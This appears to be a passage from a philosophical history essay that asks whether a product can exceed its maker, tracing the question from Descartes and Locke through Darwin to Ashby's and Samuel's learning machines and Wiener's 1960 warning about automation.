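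Descartes had considered growth of this sort in the Third Meditation. He noticed that his knowledge was gradually increasing and wondered whether he had all of God's perfections potentially. He answered that his knowledge would never become actually infinite, however long it grew, and that merely potential being is strictly nothing. The first answer rules out growth to infinity, but it gives no reason why a finite mind or machine couldn't surpass the finite thing that produced it.

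### The builder, the sculptor and the total cause

Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, argued in the Fifth Objections that a builder takes a house's reality from timber and stone, not from himself. If anything has to contain the effect beforehand, it is the material rather than the maker. Descartes replied that this can't be true of the house's form. Timber doesn't contain the perfection of a finished house, so that perfection can only have existed beforehand in the efficient cause.

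He made a related point in reply to Gassendi, who claimed that the mind creates no ideas of its own, since it assembles even a chimera, a mythical beast that is part lion and part goat, from things it has met with. Descartes answered that, by this argument, the sculptor Praxiteles never made any statues, because he didn't get the marble from within himself. The way the parts are put together makes something a chimera. This is a good reply to Gassendi, but it doesn't follow that every arrangement existed in someone's mind first. Buro didn't picture Logistello's tables beforehand, though Praxiteles may have pictured his statue before he cut the marble.

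Descartes says that an effect can't exceed its *total* efficient cause, or, in a list of axioms that he added to the Second Replies, its "first and adequate cause". This doesn't rule out an effect that exceeds its maker, because the maker may be only a partial cause, and a partial cause needn't contain everything in the effect. In Mattey's example, a child's parents might be its efficient causes, but its total cause also includes their ancestors and whatever was responsible for them.

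We therefore can't infer anything about Logistello from Buro's weakness at Othello, since he was only part of its total cause. Some of the program's openings came from its games against itself, and it would be arbitrary to leave those games out. A defender of the designer reading might say that Buro was still the one efficient cause and the other parts were only materials and tools, but Descartes himself was willing to add whatever causes a fly might need.

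In Descartes's own system, the total cause of every machine also includes God. He holds that a thing's existence at one moment doesn't guarantee its existence at the next, so something must keep it in existence, and ultimately this is God. Since God has every perfection, no machine could exceed its total cause, so the principle sets no limit on what people can build.

Without God, we have to ask how a collection of causes can contain what they produce together. Descartes considers whether many partial causes might have given him the idea of God, each supplying a different perfection. He rejects this because the unity of God's perfections is itself a perfection, which separate causes couldn't supply. But something similar is true of Praxiteles's statue, if what makes it a statue is how its parts fit together. It is also true of Logistello, whose ingredients all existed before the finished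 program, but not in the combination that played so well. The ingredients contained that combination only virtually. If the principle requires more than that, Logistello looks like a counterexample even to the total-cause reading.

Descartes denied that a body can think, which would rule out a thinking machine. When Mersenne's circle asked how he knew that thought wasn't a motion in the brain, he argued that we can clearly understand a mind without a body and a body without a mind, so they are distinct things, and no body is a mind. He didn't appeal to the causal adequacy principle, so someone who rejects this argument can accept everything he says about causes and still believe that matter thinks.

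## From Locke to Darwin: thought from matter, order without a designer

Unlike Descartes, the English philosopher John Locke came close to using the causal adequacy principle to argue that matter can't think. His *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) includes a proof of God's existence that depends on the claim that unthinking matter could never have produced a thinking being. That claim started a long dispute over whether parts that lack a power can have it once put together, a question that matters for any machine.

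### Locke on matter and thought

In Project Gutenberg's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, Locke argues that something must have existed forever, because pure nothing could never have produced anything. He adds that each of us knows at least one thinking being exists, so either some being has always been able to think, or there was once a time when nothing could. Locke rejects the second possibility because he thinks things without knowledge could no more produce a knowing being than a triangle could give itself angles that add up to more than two right angles.

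To show that matter alone can't produce thought, Locke imagines a pebble that has existed forever in an otherwise empty world. He says it would lie still forever, because matter can't set itself moving. Even if matter had always been in motion, he argues, the motion could only change the size, shape and movement of its particles. Tiny particles "knock, impel, and resist one another" just as big ones do, so he thinks people are wrong to see very fine matter as a little like spirit. He concludes that the first of all things must actually have "all the perfections that can ever after exist", which is the causal adequacy principle applied to the beginning of the world.

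The comparison with the triangle is misleading, because we can prove the fact about triangles. To show that matter can't produce thought, Locke mainly asks his readers to try to conceive of it doing so, and expects them to fail. Later in the same chapter, he answers people who deny that God could create things from nothing because we can't conceive of it. He calls it "an over-valuing ourselves" to conclude that whatever we can't understand is impossible. He points out that we can't conceive how a thought moves a hand, yet it does. This is a good reply, but a materialist could make it too. Locke might answer that he was defending the power of an infinite being, whereas matter can only knock and push, but the materialist disputes that this is all matter can do.

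Locke also considers whether a system of particles might think when no single particle does. He answers that putting particles together adds only "a new relation of position". If the system's thinking consisted in the motion of its parts, he argues, it could not be wise, because no particle knows its own motion or any other's, so none can regulate the motion. As a claim about skill, this is wrong. No component of the computer that ran Logistello knew anything about Othello or about the other components, but together they chose excellent moves. It is harder to say whether a new relation of position could produce awareness.

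Earlier in the *Essay*, however, Locke had said that we may never know whether God has given some suitably arranged system of matter the power to think. When Bishop Stillingfleet objected, Locke described God adding motion to matter, then the qualities of a rose or a peach tree, then the senses and movement of an elephant. He saw no reason why God couldn't add thought as well. This is consistent with his proof, which requires that the first cause can think but not that its materials can.

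### Clarke and Collins on wholes and parts

In 1706 the biblical scholar Henry Dodwell published a book arguing that the soul dies with the body unless God intervenes. Samuel Clarke, a clergyman and follower of Newton, replied by arguing that the soul can't be material. Anthony Collins, a wealthy free-thinker who had befriended Locke in Locke's last years, attacked that argument. Their exchange continued until 1708 and ran to more than 400 pages.

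Clarke asks us to imagine three hundred particles a mile apart, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins*. Nobody would say that they make up one conscious being. If we move them together until they touch, they are still three hundred distinct things, and Clarke can't see how any arrangement could turn them into one mind. He also argues that if matter were conscious by nature, every particle would have its own consciousness, and a person would be many conscious beings instead of one.

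Collins answered with the example of a rose, which can produce a sweet smell in us although none of its particles can do so alone. He thought consciousness might be a similar power of the brain. Philosophers now call such a property *emergent*, meaning that the whole has it but none of its parts does. Collins didn't use the word, which George Henry Lewes first used in this philosophical sense in 1875 (Uzgalis 2025, *Notes to Anthony Collins*).

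Clarke denied that any real quality is emergent. He thought that every real quality of a material thing is the sum of qualities of its parts, as the height of a wall is the sum of the heights of its bricks and mortar. Smells and colours, he said, are effects in the perceiver and don't belong to the object, while magnetism and gravity are only names for the effects of certain motions. But consciousness, he argued, is certainly real, so if it belonged to the brain, it would have to be the sum of many small consciousnesses in its particles. This is a strict form of the causal adequacy principle because it accepts only formal containment, which requires the parts to have the same kind of quality as the whole.

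In *Does Matter Think?*, Barham and Keck reprint part of Collins's 1707 reply to Clarke. Collins accuses Clarke of arguing from ignorance, since even if all the powers we know of in matter add up the way height does, matter may have others that don't. He also argues that a new power in the whole would have a cause, namely the different powers of the parts "uniting in one Operation". Collins can therefore accept that everything has a cause without accepting that a cause must already have what it gives, two claims that Descartes had conflated.

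Collins also used the example of an eye. Every piece of a divided lump of matter has a size, but altering even a small part of an eye may leave it useless for seeing. The eye's power therefore depends on how its parts are organised and isn't spread among them as size is. Clarke replied that the eye's power to see isn't a real quality. This reply protects his rule, but he could dismiss any counterexample in the same way, and the same reasoning would imply that Logistello's skill at Othello wasn't real either.

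Clarke did better when Collins tried to explain what kind of power consciousness is. Attfield (1977) describes this exchange in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*. Collins observed that a round body needn't have round parts, but its parts do have shapes, and roundness is a kind of shape. In the same way, he suggested, consciousness could be a kind of motion, even if the motions of the brain's particles aren't individually conscious. Clarke replied that a circle and its arcs follow the same formula, so it isn't surprising that arcs make up a circle, but it is much less obvious that movements make up a thought. He quoted the materialist Hobbes, who had written that motion can only produce motion.

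Attfield thinks Collins's case "looks thin indeed", given the assumptions the two men shared. Marleen Rozemond argues that Collins lost because he conceded that a whole's qualities must be of the same general kind as those of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result a stand-off, partly because Collins also followed Locke in holding that God could make an exception for thought. But Clarke seems to have believed that the soul takes up space, and Collins pointed out that anything that does so must be divisible, at least by God. By Clarke's own argument, a divisible soul couldn't be conscious.

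I think Collins was right that, in general, a whole can have properties its parts lack, and Clarke was right that consciousness is a special case. Uzgalis notes that later discoveries about molecules, cells and organs underline the importance of properties that depend on organisation. Someone who knows the parts of a clock and how they fit together can work out that it will keep time, although no single wheel does. But nobody has been able to work out from a description of the brain's particles that the brain must be conscious. A program's skill is more like timekeeping than consciousness in this respect, because we can trace it through the program's calculations.

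### Hume on causes

Collins had tried to find a kind of motion that could plausibly add up to thought. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that this wasn't necessary. In the section *Of the immateriality of the soul*, he first presents the case against thinking matter. It seems absurd, he says, that motion in a circle should be only motion while motion in an ellipse is a moral reflection, or that two round particles should cause a pain by colliding. He says that few people have been able to resist this argument, yet nothing is easier to refute.

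His refutation depends on how we learn about causes. According to Hume, we never perceive a connection between a cause and its effect. We only find that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. He asks us to imagine a lever with a one-pound weight at each end. However closely we inspect the weights, we won't find anything in them that makes their motion depend on their distance from the centre. We know that it does only because we have seen levers tip. If an arrangement of bodies can't cause thought because it is "nothing but a position of bodies", then by the same reasoning it can't make a lever tip either.

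Hume concludes that, before we consult experience, "any thing may produce any thing". He thinks we do experience matter causing thought, since everyone notices that bodily changes, such as those caused by fever or wine, change what they think and feel. He answers the objection that this shows only a union between body and soul by separating the question of what thoughts belong to from the question of what causes them. Motion, he says, "actually is" a cause of thought.

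In *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, Hume nevertheless gives eight rules for identifying causes, including the rule that the same cause always produces the same effect. He also warns against assuming that an effect will always increase with its cause. Reducing a pleasant heat reduces the pleasure, but increasing the heat too far causes pain.

Hume then argues that if a cause must have a connection to its effect that the mind can grasp, nothing would count as a cause, not even God, because we can't perceive how anyone's will produces its effects. Some philosophers had said that God acts directly wherever we see no connection between events. Hume replies that we see no connection between ourselves and our choices either, so on their view God would be the author of all our actions, including the bad ones.

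Hume's criticism of the causal adequacy principle doesn't depend on his view that causation is nothing more than regular succession. Many philosophers reject that view. Thomas Reid, for example, objected that day regularly follows night, though night doesn't cause day. But someone can believe that acid has a real power to dissolve zinc and still admit that people had to discover this by trying it. A defender might reply that the principle sets a limit on all causes rather than predicting what any particular one will do. The defender then has to explain how anyone knows about the limit. If people learned it from experience, then Logistello's score, which is also experience, counts against the designer reading.

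### Order from trees, soil and watches

Hume took up the origin of order in his later *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). The character Cleanthes compares the world to "one great machine" and infers that it has an intelligent maker, as human machines do. His opponent Philo objects that Cleanthes is judging the whole universe by "one very small part of nature", namely human beings working on the matter within their reach. Philo suggests that the world might just as well have grown from a seed.

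A third character, Demea, asks how order can come from something that doesn't perceive the order it gives. Hume has Philo answer that this happens all around us. A tree gives order to the trees that spring from it without knowing anything about that order, and animals do the same for their young. Philo adds that anyone who says all this order ultimately comes from design is assuming what they need to prove.

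This shows that a thing can produce order without understanding it. But it doesn't show that order can increase, because an oak that produces an acorn only passes on the kind of order it already has.

John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, attacked the causal adequacy principle more directly. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he listed as a fallacy the belief that the conditions of a phenomenon must resemble the phenomenon. He admitted that they often do, as when a seal leaves its shape in wax, but thought it a mistake to treat this as a law. Physicians had once recommended the lungs of a fox for asthma because foxes breathe well, and turmeric for jaundice because it is yellow. Mill found the same error in the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who had argued that mind and matter can't act on each other because they have nothing in common.

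In "Theism", an essay published in 1874, the year after his death, Mill considers the argument that only a mind could have produced minds, because no cause can produce anything nobler than itself. He replies that plants and animals are far nobler than the "soil and manure" they come from. This counterexample works only if the soil is the cause, but a plant also needs a seed, which came from another plant, as with Philo's tree. To answer the principle fully, Mill needed a case in which the pattern itself improved as it passed from one generation to the next.

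The English clergyman William Paley considered this chain of parents in *Natural Theology* (1802). Paley is famous for arguing that anyone who found a watch on the ground would infer that it had a maker. *Animals and Machines*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, points out that he then made the case harder for himself by imagining that the watch contained moulds, lathes and files for making another watch like itself.

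The French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle had joked about the idea in 1683. Mocking the view that animals are machines, he observed that a male and a female dog-machine will eventually produce a third little machine, but two watches can lie side by side all their lives without producing another. Paley took the idea seriously and found that it made no difference to his argument. The watch on the ground might have come from an earlier watch, and that one from another, but every watch in the series would be just as intricate as the last, so we would still need to explain the design however far back we went.

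Paley also acknowledged that if the difficulty got smaller the further back we went, then by going back indefinitely "we might exhaust it". But his watches made exact copies of themselves, so the difficulty never shrank. He didn't consider a series in which the copies varied slightly and the better timekeepers left more descendants. Such a series could begin with something much simpler than a watch.

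### Natural selection

Charles Darwin described such a series in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Living things vary, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' variations. Far more are born than can survive. Those with helpful variations are more likely to live and breed, so these variations become more common. Further variations then arise among the descendants. Darwin called this process natural selection.

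Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, who had been changing pigeons and dogs by selection for centuries. A breeder who wants a faster greyhound doesn't have to run fast or know how muscles work. He only has to race the dogs and breed from the winners. In nature there is no breeder, and the test is whether an animal survives and reproduces.

Darwin admitted that the evolution of the eye by natural selection seemed absurd at first. But living animals have eyes of many grades of complexity, and the simplest are little more than a nerve coated with pigment. If each grade is useful to the animal that has it, a line of animals can evolve from one grade to the next without anything directing it toward a finished eye.

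In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated how long an eye would take to evolve. They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one, and worked out a series of small changes that each made vision sharper. It took 1,829 changes of 1 per cent to reach an eye with a lens, like that of a fish. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, this would take fewer than 400,000 generations. Their calculation leaves out much, including the origin of the light-sensitive cells and the evolution of a brain that can use the image. But it shows that Paley's difficulty gets smaller as we trace the eye back to simpler stages.

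### How selection finds a phrase

A simple calculation shows why small steps matter so much. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that looks for a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, counting spaces. Each can be any of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space, so the number of possible strings is

27 × 27 × … × 27 = 27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰.

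A computer that tried a billion random strings every second would need about 4 × 10²³ years to try that many, more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe.

Cumulative selection works differently, because it keeps partial successes and builds on them. A simple version of the program goes like this:

1. Start with a random string. On average, about one of its 28 characters will be right.
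2. Make 100 copies. In each copy, pick one position at random and put a random symbol there.
3. Compare the copies and the original with the target phrase, and keep whichever has the most characters right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the string that was kept.

There are 28 × 27 = 756 possible single-character changes to a string. If 27 characters are wrong, 27 of those changes are improvements, so among 100 copies there will almost certainly be at least one better string. The following table shows how improvements get rarer as the string gets closer to the target phrase.

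| Characters still wrong | Improving changes, out of 756 | Chance of an improvement in one generation | Average wait, in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | 97% | 1.0 |
| 14 | 14 | 85% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 48% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 8.1 |

The waits for all 27 characters add up to about 47 generations, or 4,700 copies. Dawkins reported similar results for his own program, which reached the phrase in 43, 64 and 41 generations on three runs.

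The program succeeds because a string with 15 correct characters scores better than one with 14, not because it is fast or lucky. If it rewarded only the complete phrase, selection couldn't favor one wrong string over another, and the program would be back to searching blindly through about 10⁴⁰ possible strings. So the example also shows that natural selection should fail when the intermediate steps aren't useful.

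### Who supplied the target?

An obvious objection is that Dawkins typed the phrase into the program at the start, so the program merely copied it out slowly.

The objection is correct about this program, and Dawkins himself said the example is misleading because evolution has no distant target. The program doesn't exceed its author in any way, since he knew the line before he ran it. It only shows how much faster cumulative selection is than pure chance.

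But selection needs only an evaluation signal, which can work without any description of the result. Nilsson and Pelger scored each stage by how much detail the eye could pick out, and you can measure that without knowing what a lens is. In nature, survival can provide the signal, because an animal that spots a predator a moment earlier is more likely to survive.

A critic can ask where the signal came from. Dawkins supplied it for the phrase program. In nature, it arises because animals need food, can be eaten and don't all leave offspring. A believer may say that God arranged the world so that this would happen, and natural selection doesn't rule that out. Some critics restate the objection in terms of information, saying that the environment must already hold whatever selection puts into the animal. If so, the environment holds an eye only virtually, and a cause can do that without any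 competence of its own.

Natural selection also can't explain the first thing that reproduced, because selection only starts once there are copies that vary. Paley could have pressed this point, but the first such thing could have been far simpler than a watch, which leaves much less to explain than he thought.

### "Absolute Ignorance"

In *The Darwinian Theory of the Transmutation of Species Examined* (1868), Darwin's critic Robert Beverley MacKenzie complained that in the theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer". He wrote its basic principle in capital letters, that to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He understood how radical this principle was. He called it a "strange inversion of reasoning" and clearly expected his readers to find it ridiculous.

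The American philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted the passage with delight, because he thought MacKenzie had described the theory exactly and was wrong only in thinking it absurd. In a 2009 paper named after MacKenzie's phrase, Dennett paired Darwin with the mathematician Alan Turing, who had shown that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett called their shared discovery "competence without comprehension". He called the older view, that it takes a big clever thing to make a lesser thing, the "trickle-down theory of creation". Proclus's Proposition 7, that every producer is better than its product, states that theory in nearly its purest form.

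The evolution of the eye is enough to refute the claim that competence always needs a more competent maker. Mutation and selection can't see or plan, but they produced animals that see and people who plan and build telescopes. Even if evolution is exempt from the rule because it has no designer, it's hard to explain why the rule should hold for people. A human designer can do everything a blind process does, by producing variations and keeping the ones that work, and can also think about which variations to try.

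Natural selection doesn't fully explain consciousness. Suppose that pain makes an animal pull away from fire, and that animals which pull away leave more young. Selection can then explain why so many animals feel pain, given that some arrangements of matter feel it, but not why any arrangement of matter feels anything. Selection acts on what animals do, and a creature that pulled away without feeling pain would survive just as well, if such a creature is possible. So selection can't answer the question that divided Clarke and Collins. Some philosophers today, called panpsychists, agree with Clarke that consciousness can't come from parts that entirely lack it. They conclude that the basic constituents of matter must already have some form of it, which is the option Clarke thought nobody would accept.

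## Can a machine outplay its designer? From Lovelace to Wiener, 1843 to 1960

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an Italian engineer's paper on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The Engine would have taken its instructions from punched cards. In her notes, which were longer than the paper, Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People still quote her against the idea of a creative machine.

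Lovelace didn't want her readers to expect too much of the Engine, but she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form. She also expected people to gain new insights into mathematics by preparing it for the machine.

Her sentence could mean that we must know how to do the task ourselves, or only that we must know how to write instructions that will get it done. The first claim amounts to the designer reading of the causal adequacy principle, and Logistello is a counterexample to it, because Buro played Othello badly but knew how to write the program. The second claim is true of every program and puts no limit on how good a program can be. People who quote Lovelace against machines usually need the first claim.

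### Turing's surprises and the child machine

Turing replied to what he called "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she hadn't ruled out machines that learn, but only had no reason to expect one.

Turing considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He doubted that people could either, since someone's original work may be only the growth of a seed that a teacher planted. That is a fair reply to anyone who holds machines to a higher standard than people, but it leaves open the possibility that neither machines nor people are original.

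Turing thought it better to ask whether a machine can surprise us. He said machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly or wrongly assumed that two voltages were equal. He expected critics to credit these surprises to him rather than to the machine. They have a point, because even a pocket calculator can surprise a person.

His explanation of why people expect no surprises is more useful. He blamed the assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Someone who makes this mistake will see no value in merely working out consequences. But a chess player who knows the rules still has nearly all the work left to do, and so does a programmer who has typed the rules into a computer.

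Turing also proposed building a machine that could learn. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind, which would be simpler than imitating an adult's, and then teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

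Turing noted that the teacher of such a machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it. A teacher who only rewards and punishes can train a pupil to do what the teacher can't, much as someone who sings badly can still hear when a pupil is off key. A defender of the designer reading may say that the pupil would still get all its skill from the teacher, and that might be true if the teacher instead supplied the right answer every time. In 1950, teaching a machine by reward and punishment was mostly a plan. Turing had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

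### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann studied machines that build other machines. He wanted to design an automaton that could produce another "as complex as itself or even more so", in the words of *The New Machine*.

In a 1948 lecture, von Neumann began with a reason to think that a machine could only build machines simpler than itself. The builder must contain a complete description of its product, as well as parts that can read the description and do the work, so each generation should be simpler than the last. The argument is close to Proclus's claim that a product that can't produce anything must be inferior to its producer. But von Neumann pointed out that living things reproduce without getting simpler, and that over long periods they have become more complex.

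He then described a machine that avoids the problem. It floats in a supply of loose parts and has three components:

1. A constructor reads a tape of instructions and builds whatever the tape describes.
2. A copier duplicates the tape without acting on it.
3. A controller runs the other two in turn and puts the new tape into the new machine.

If the tape describes these three components, the machine reproduces itself by building another set of them and giving that set a copy of the tape. The copier can duplicate the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would require a description of that description, and so on forever. We can also add a description of another machine, such as a loom, to the tape. The parent then builds a copy of itself and a loom, which together have more parts than the parent had.

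Von Neumann concluded that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can build others as complex as themselves, or more so, and that complexity must decline from parent to offspring only below that threshold. A defender of the causal adequacy principle can reply that the tape already contained the loom, at least virtually, and ask who wrote the tape. Von Neumann observed that a random change to the tape would act like a mutation, and that most such changes would do harm. So his machine makes an increase in complexity possible, but a useful increase also requires something to select the better tapes.

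### Ashby's mediocre chess player

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had been building machines that selected their own settings. In March 1952, at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, he asked whether a machine could exceed its designer. According to Asaro (1999) in *Bibliography*, a list of Ashby's publications, the discussion takes up four pages of the conference transactions.

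Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He ruled out winning by brute calculation by limiting the machine to looking as far ahead as its designer could, which for a mediocre player might be three moves. The machine would have to win by judging positions better than the designer could have taught it to. Ashby proposed that it vary its play at random and use its wins and losses to decide which variations to keep.

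Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war, replied that randomness adds no information. He was right about randomness, since tossing a coin to choose between two openings gives a machine no information about chess. But Ashby's machine would also receive the results of its games. If it won 70 games out of 100 with one opening and 40 out of 100 with the other, it would have information about those openings that its designer might lack. Information theory makes this answer exact by measuring how much information the machine can get from such results.

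Turing had used a small puzzle to show how random trials can help. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, we can pick numbers at random until one works. (The answer is 81.) Picking the candidates requires no knowledge of arithmetic, which is needed only to test them.

Later that year, Ashby published "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. The preface to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected writings, summarises the article as a reply to the argument from design, the argument for God's existence based on the order in nature. That argument relies on the supposedly self-evident claim that a machine can't show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby answered that it can, if the designer lets it use information from its own experience.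 The preface concludes that the machine's true designer is the explicit designer together with the environment.

This conclusion gives up the designer reading and keeps something like the total-cause reading. It also weakens the argument from design, because we can no longer work out from the order in an animal how much of it an intelligent designer must have supplied, though it doesn't show that there was no such designer. "Designer" is a strange word for the environment. A chess opponent who beats the machine isn't trying to improve it, but the defeat is still evidence that something in the machine's play may need to change.

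### Amplifying a choice

Ashby went further in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), arguing that people could start building machines to solve problems beyond the human intellect. He thought we admire geniuses for the wrong thing, since new ideas are easy to produce. He calculated that a short equation of 13 symbols can be coded as 73 binary digits. If we record whether each molecule in a cubic centimetre of air turns left or right when it collides with another, the digits for that equation appear in the record more than a hundred thousand times a second. So do the digits for every false equation of the same length. As children learn mathematics, they become more selective and write fewer equations, because they stop writing the false ones.

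If intelligence is mostly selection, a machine could select the right candidate from a random source. Ashby then considered the objection that a designer's machine "can select only what he has made it to select", and so can do no more than the designer. Ashby called this argument "clearly plausible" and answered it with a comparison.

He supposed that medieval engineers must often have said that no machine worked by a man could put out more work than the man put in. Yet a stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running. This doesn't break the law of conservation of energy, because the process has two stages. The stoker uses a little energy to move the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal then releases much more.

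Ashby looked for selections that work in the same way. A gardener who picks a sieve doesn't pick out the stones in the soil. He picks the thing that will pick them out. In another example, Ashby wants a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green, and his secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory. We can measure the two selections in bits, where one bit is a choice between two alternatives and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives:

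Ashby: log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Secretary: log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

So a one-bit choice has set off a 15.6-bit choice, though both people have selected the same plumber.

The example answers the critic's claim that a selection can't be larger than the choice that set it off, but it doesn't show that a larger selection is a better one. If the secretary had picked a number with her eyes closed, she would still have selected one out of 50,000. The number of bits measures how many alternatives she rejected, not whether she was right to reject them. She finds the right number because the directory matches names to numbers, just as the factory runs because the coal contains energy. In both cases the extra comes from something other than the person who starts the process, which Ashby's argument allows.

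The machine needs a test for success if it is to outdo its designer at a hard problem. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and a minimum family income above £500 a year. Anyone can check whether a country meets these conditions without knowing how to bring them about. Ashby imagined connecting the economy to a machine that would keep making changes until all three conditions held. The machine would have a "power of veto" over every other state, so the economy could settle only in one that met them.

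Ashby had already built a much simpler device on this principle, the homeostat. Its four boxes of electrical parts acted on one another, and its goal was to keep four needles near the centre. Whenever the needles moved too far away, the device tried other combinations of settings until they settled. Ashby gave it about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, without working out which would succeed. This shows that a machine can find a solution its designer didn't choose, though balancing needles is much simpler than running an economy.

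Ashby admitted that a machine might take far too long to find an answer this way. If a problem had a thousand parts, with a hundred options for each, there would be 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, combinations. A machine that tested a million of them every microsecond would need more than 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if it could judge each part separately, it would need at most 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one test a second. Dawkins's *Hamlet* program was also fast because each correct letter counted separately. Ashby noted "the closest formal similarity" between his method and Darwinian selection.

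Few problems divide so neatly, but Ashby thought that social and economic problems often divide in part. He also thought that machines could save more time by using existing knowledge or by searching a model instead of the real world. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams, for example, located Neptune with pencil and paper in a few months, when a telescope search might have taken a lifetime. A model would also spare people from living through each of the machine's mistakes.

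Ashby overstated what an intelligence-amplifier might do. A modern workman supplies about a tenth of a horsepower himself and can use a thousand. Amplifying intelligence by the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would give a brain-worker "an I.Q. of a million". But an IQ shows how someone compares with other people, so multiplying it by ten thousand makes no sense. His argument requires only that a machine can select well where its designer can't.

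### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer at IBM, had a checkers program running in 1952 and one that learned in 1955, which he demonstrated on television the following February. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only eight or ten hours of play.

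The program looked a few moves ahead, usually at least three and sometimes as many as twenty, counting each side's moves separately. It then scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose the move that was best for itself. It calculated the scores with what Samuel called a scoring polynomial, which was mostly a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₆t₁₆

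Each *t* is a feature of the position, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other. Each *c* is a weight that sets how much the feature counts, and in which direction. Samuel gave the program a list of 38 features, and it used 16 at a time. He didn't give it the weights, because he didn't know how much each feature should count or even whether some of them were good or bad for the side that had them.

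To find the weights, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the board on its previous turn with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. The new score could serve as a correction because looking further ahead makes even a crude scoring method more reliable.

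From time to time, Alpha also dropped a feature that seemed useless and tried one from the reserve list. If Alpha won the game, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case no small change could improve the current weights. Later programs developed this kind of self-play much further.

Samuel described how the play developed over the first 28 games:

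| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3–4 | "extremely poor" |
| 8–14 | 6–1 | steadily better, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5–2 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2–5 | "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha won fewer games as the play improved, partly because Beta kept taking over the weights that had beaten it. The learning was also erratic. Samuel found that bad moves by the opponent often distorted it, and that the program gave new features too much weight too soon. After he corrected these faults, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, drew 6 and lost 4. About halfway through, the program detected that many features had started with the wrong signs, so it had been counting strengths as weaknesses or the reverse.

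The evidence that the program outplayed Samuel is weaker than the evidence that Logistello outplayed Buro. Samuel's account of the tests relies on other players' opinions and gives no score for games against himself. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the program began beating its creator "quite early on". But after 28 games the program still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one king in a double corner. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement that "never lived up to the billing that it received", and says it gave people the false impression that checkers was a solved game.

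A program only has to beat its designer to refute the designer reading, though, even if it is no champion. Samuel had contributed a great deal, including the list of features, since he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. But he had deliberately left out standard openings and other expert advice, and the weights that made the features useful came from the program's games. In Lovelace's terms, he knew how to order a computer to look for good weights without knowing what they were.

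### Wiener against Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had named cybernetics, thought programs like Samuel's were a warning. During the war he had worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Malapi-Nelson (2015) explains in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* that a shell could take twenty seconds to reach the right height, so the device had to predict a plane's position from its earlier path. Wiener knew from this work how much could happen before a person had time to react.

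In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He complained that people used this belief to dismiss the dangers of machines, assuming that whatever we make must remain under our control. He argued that a machine can go beyond "some of the limitations" of its designers, which may make it dangerous as well as effective. Mendon-Plasek, in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, argues that researchers in the early 1950s already often justified machine learning by the originality of machines.

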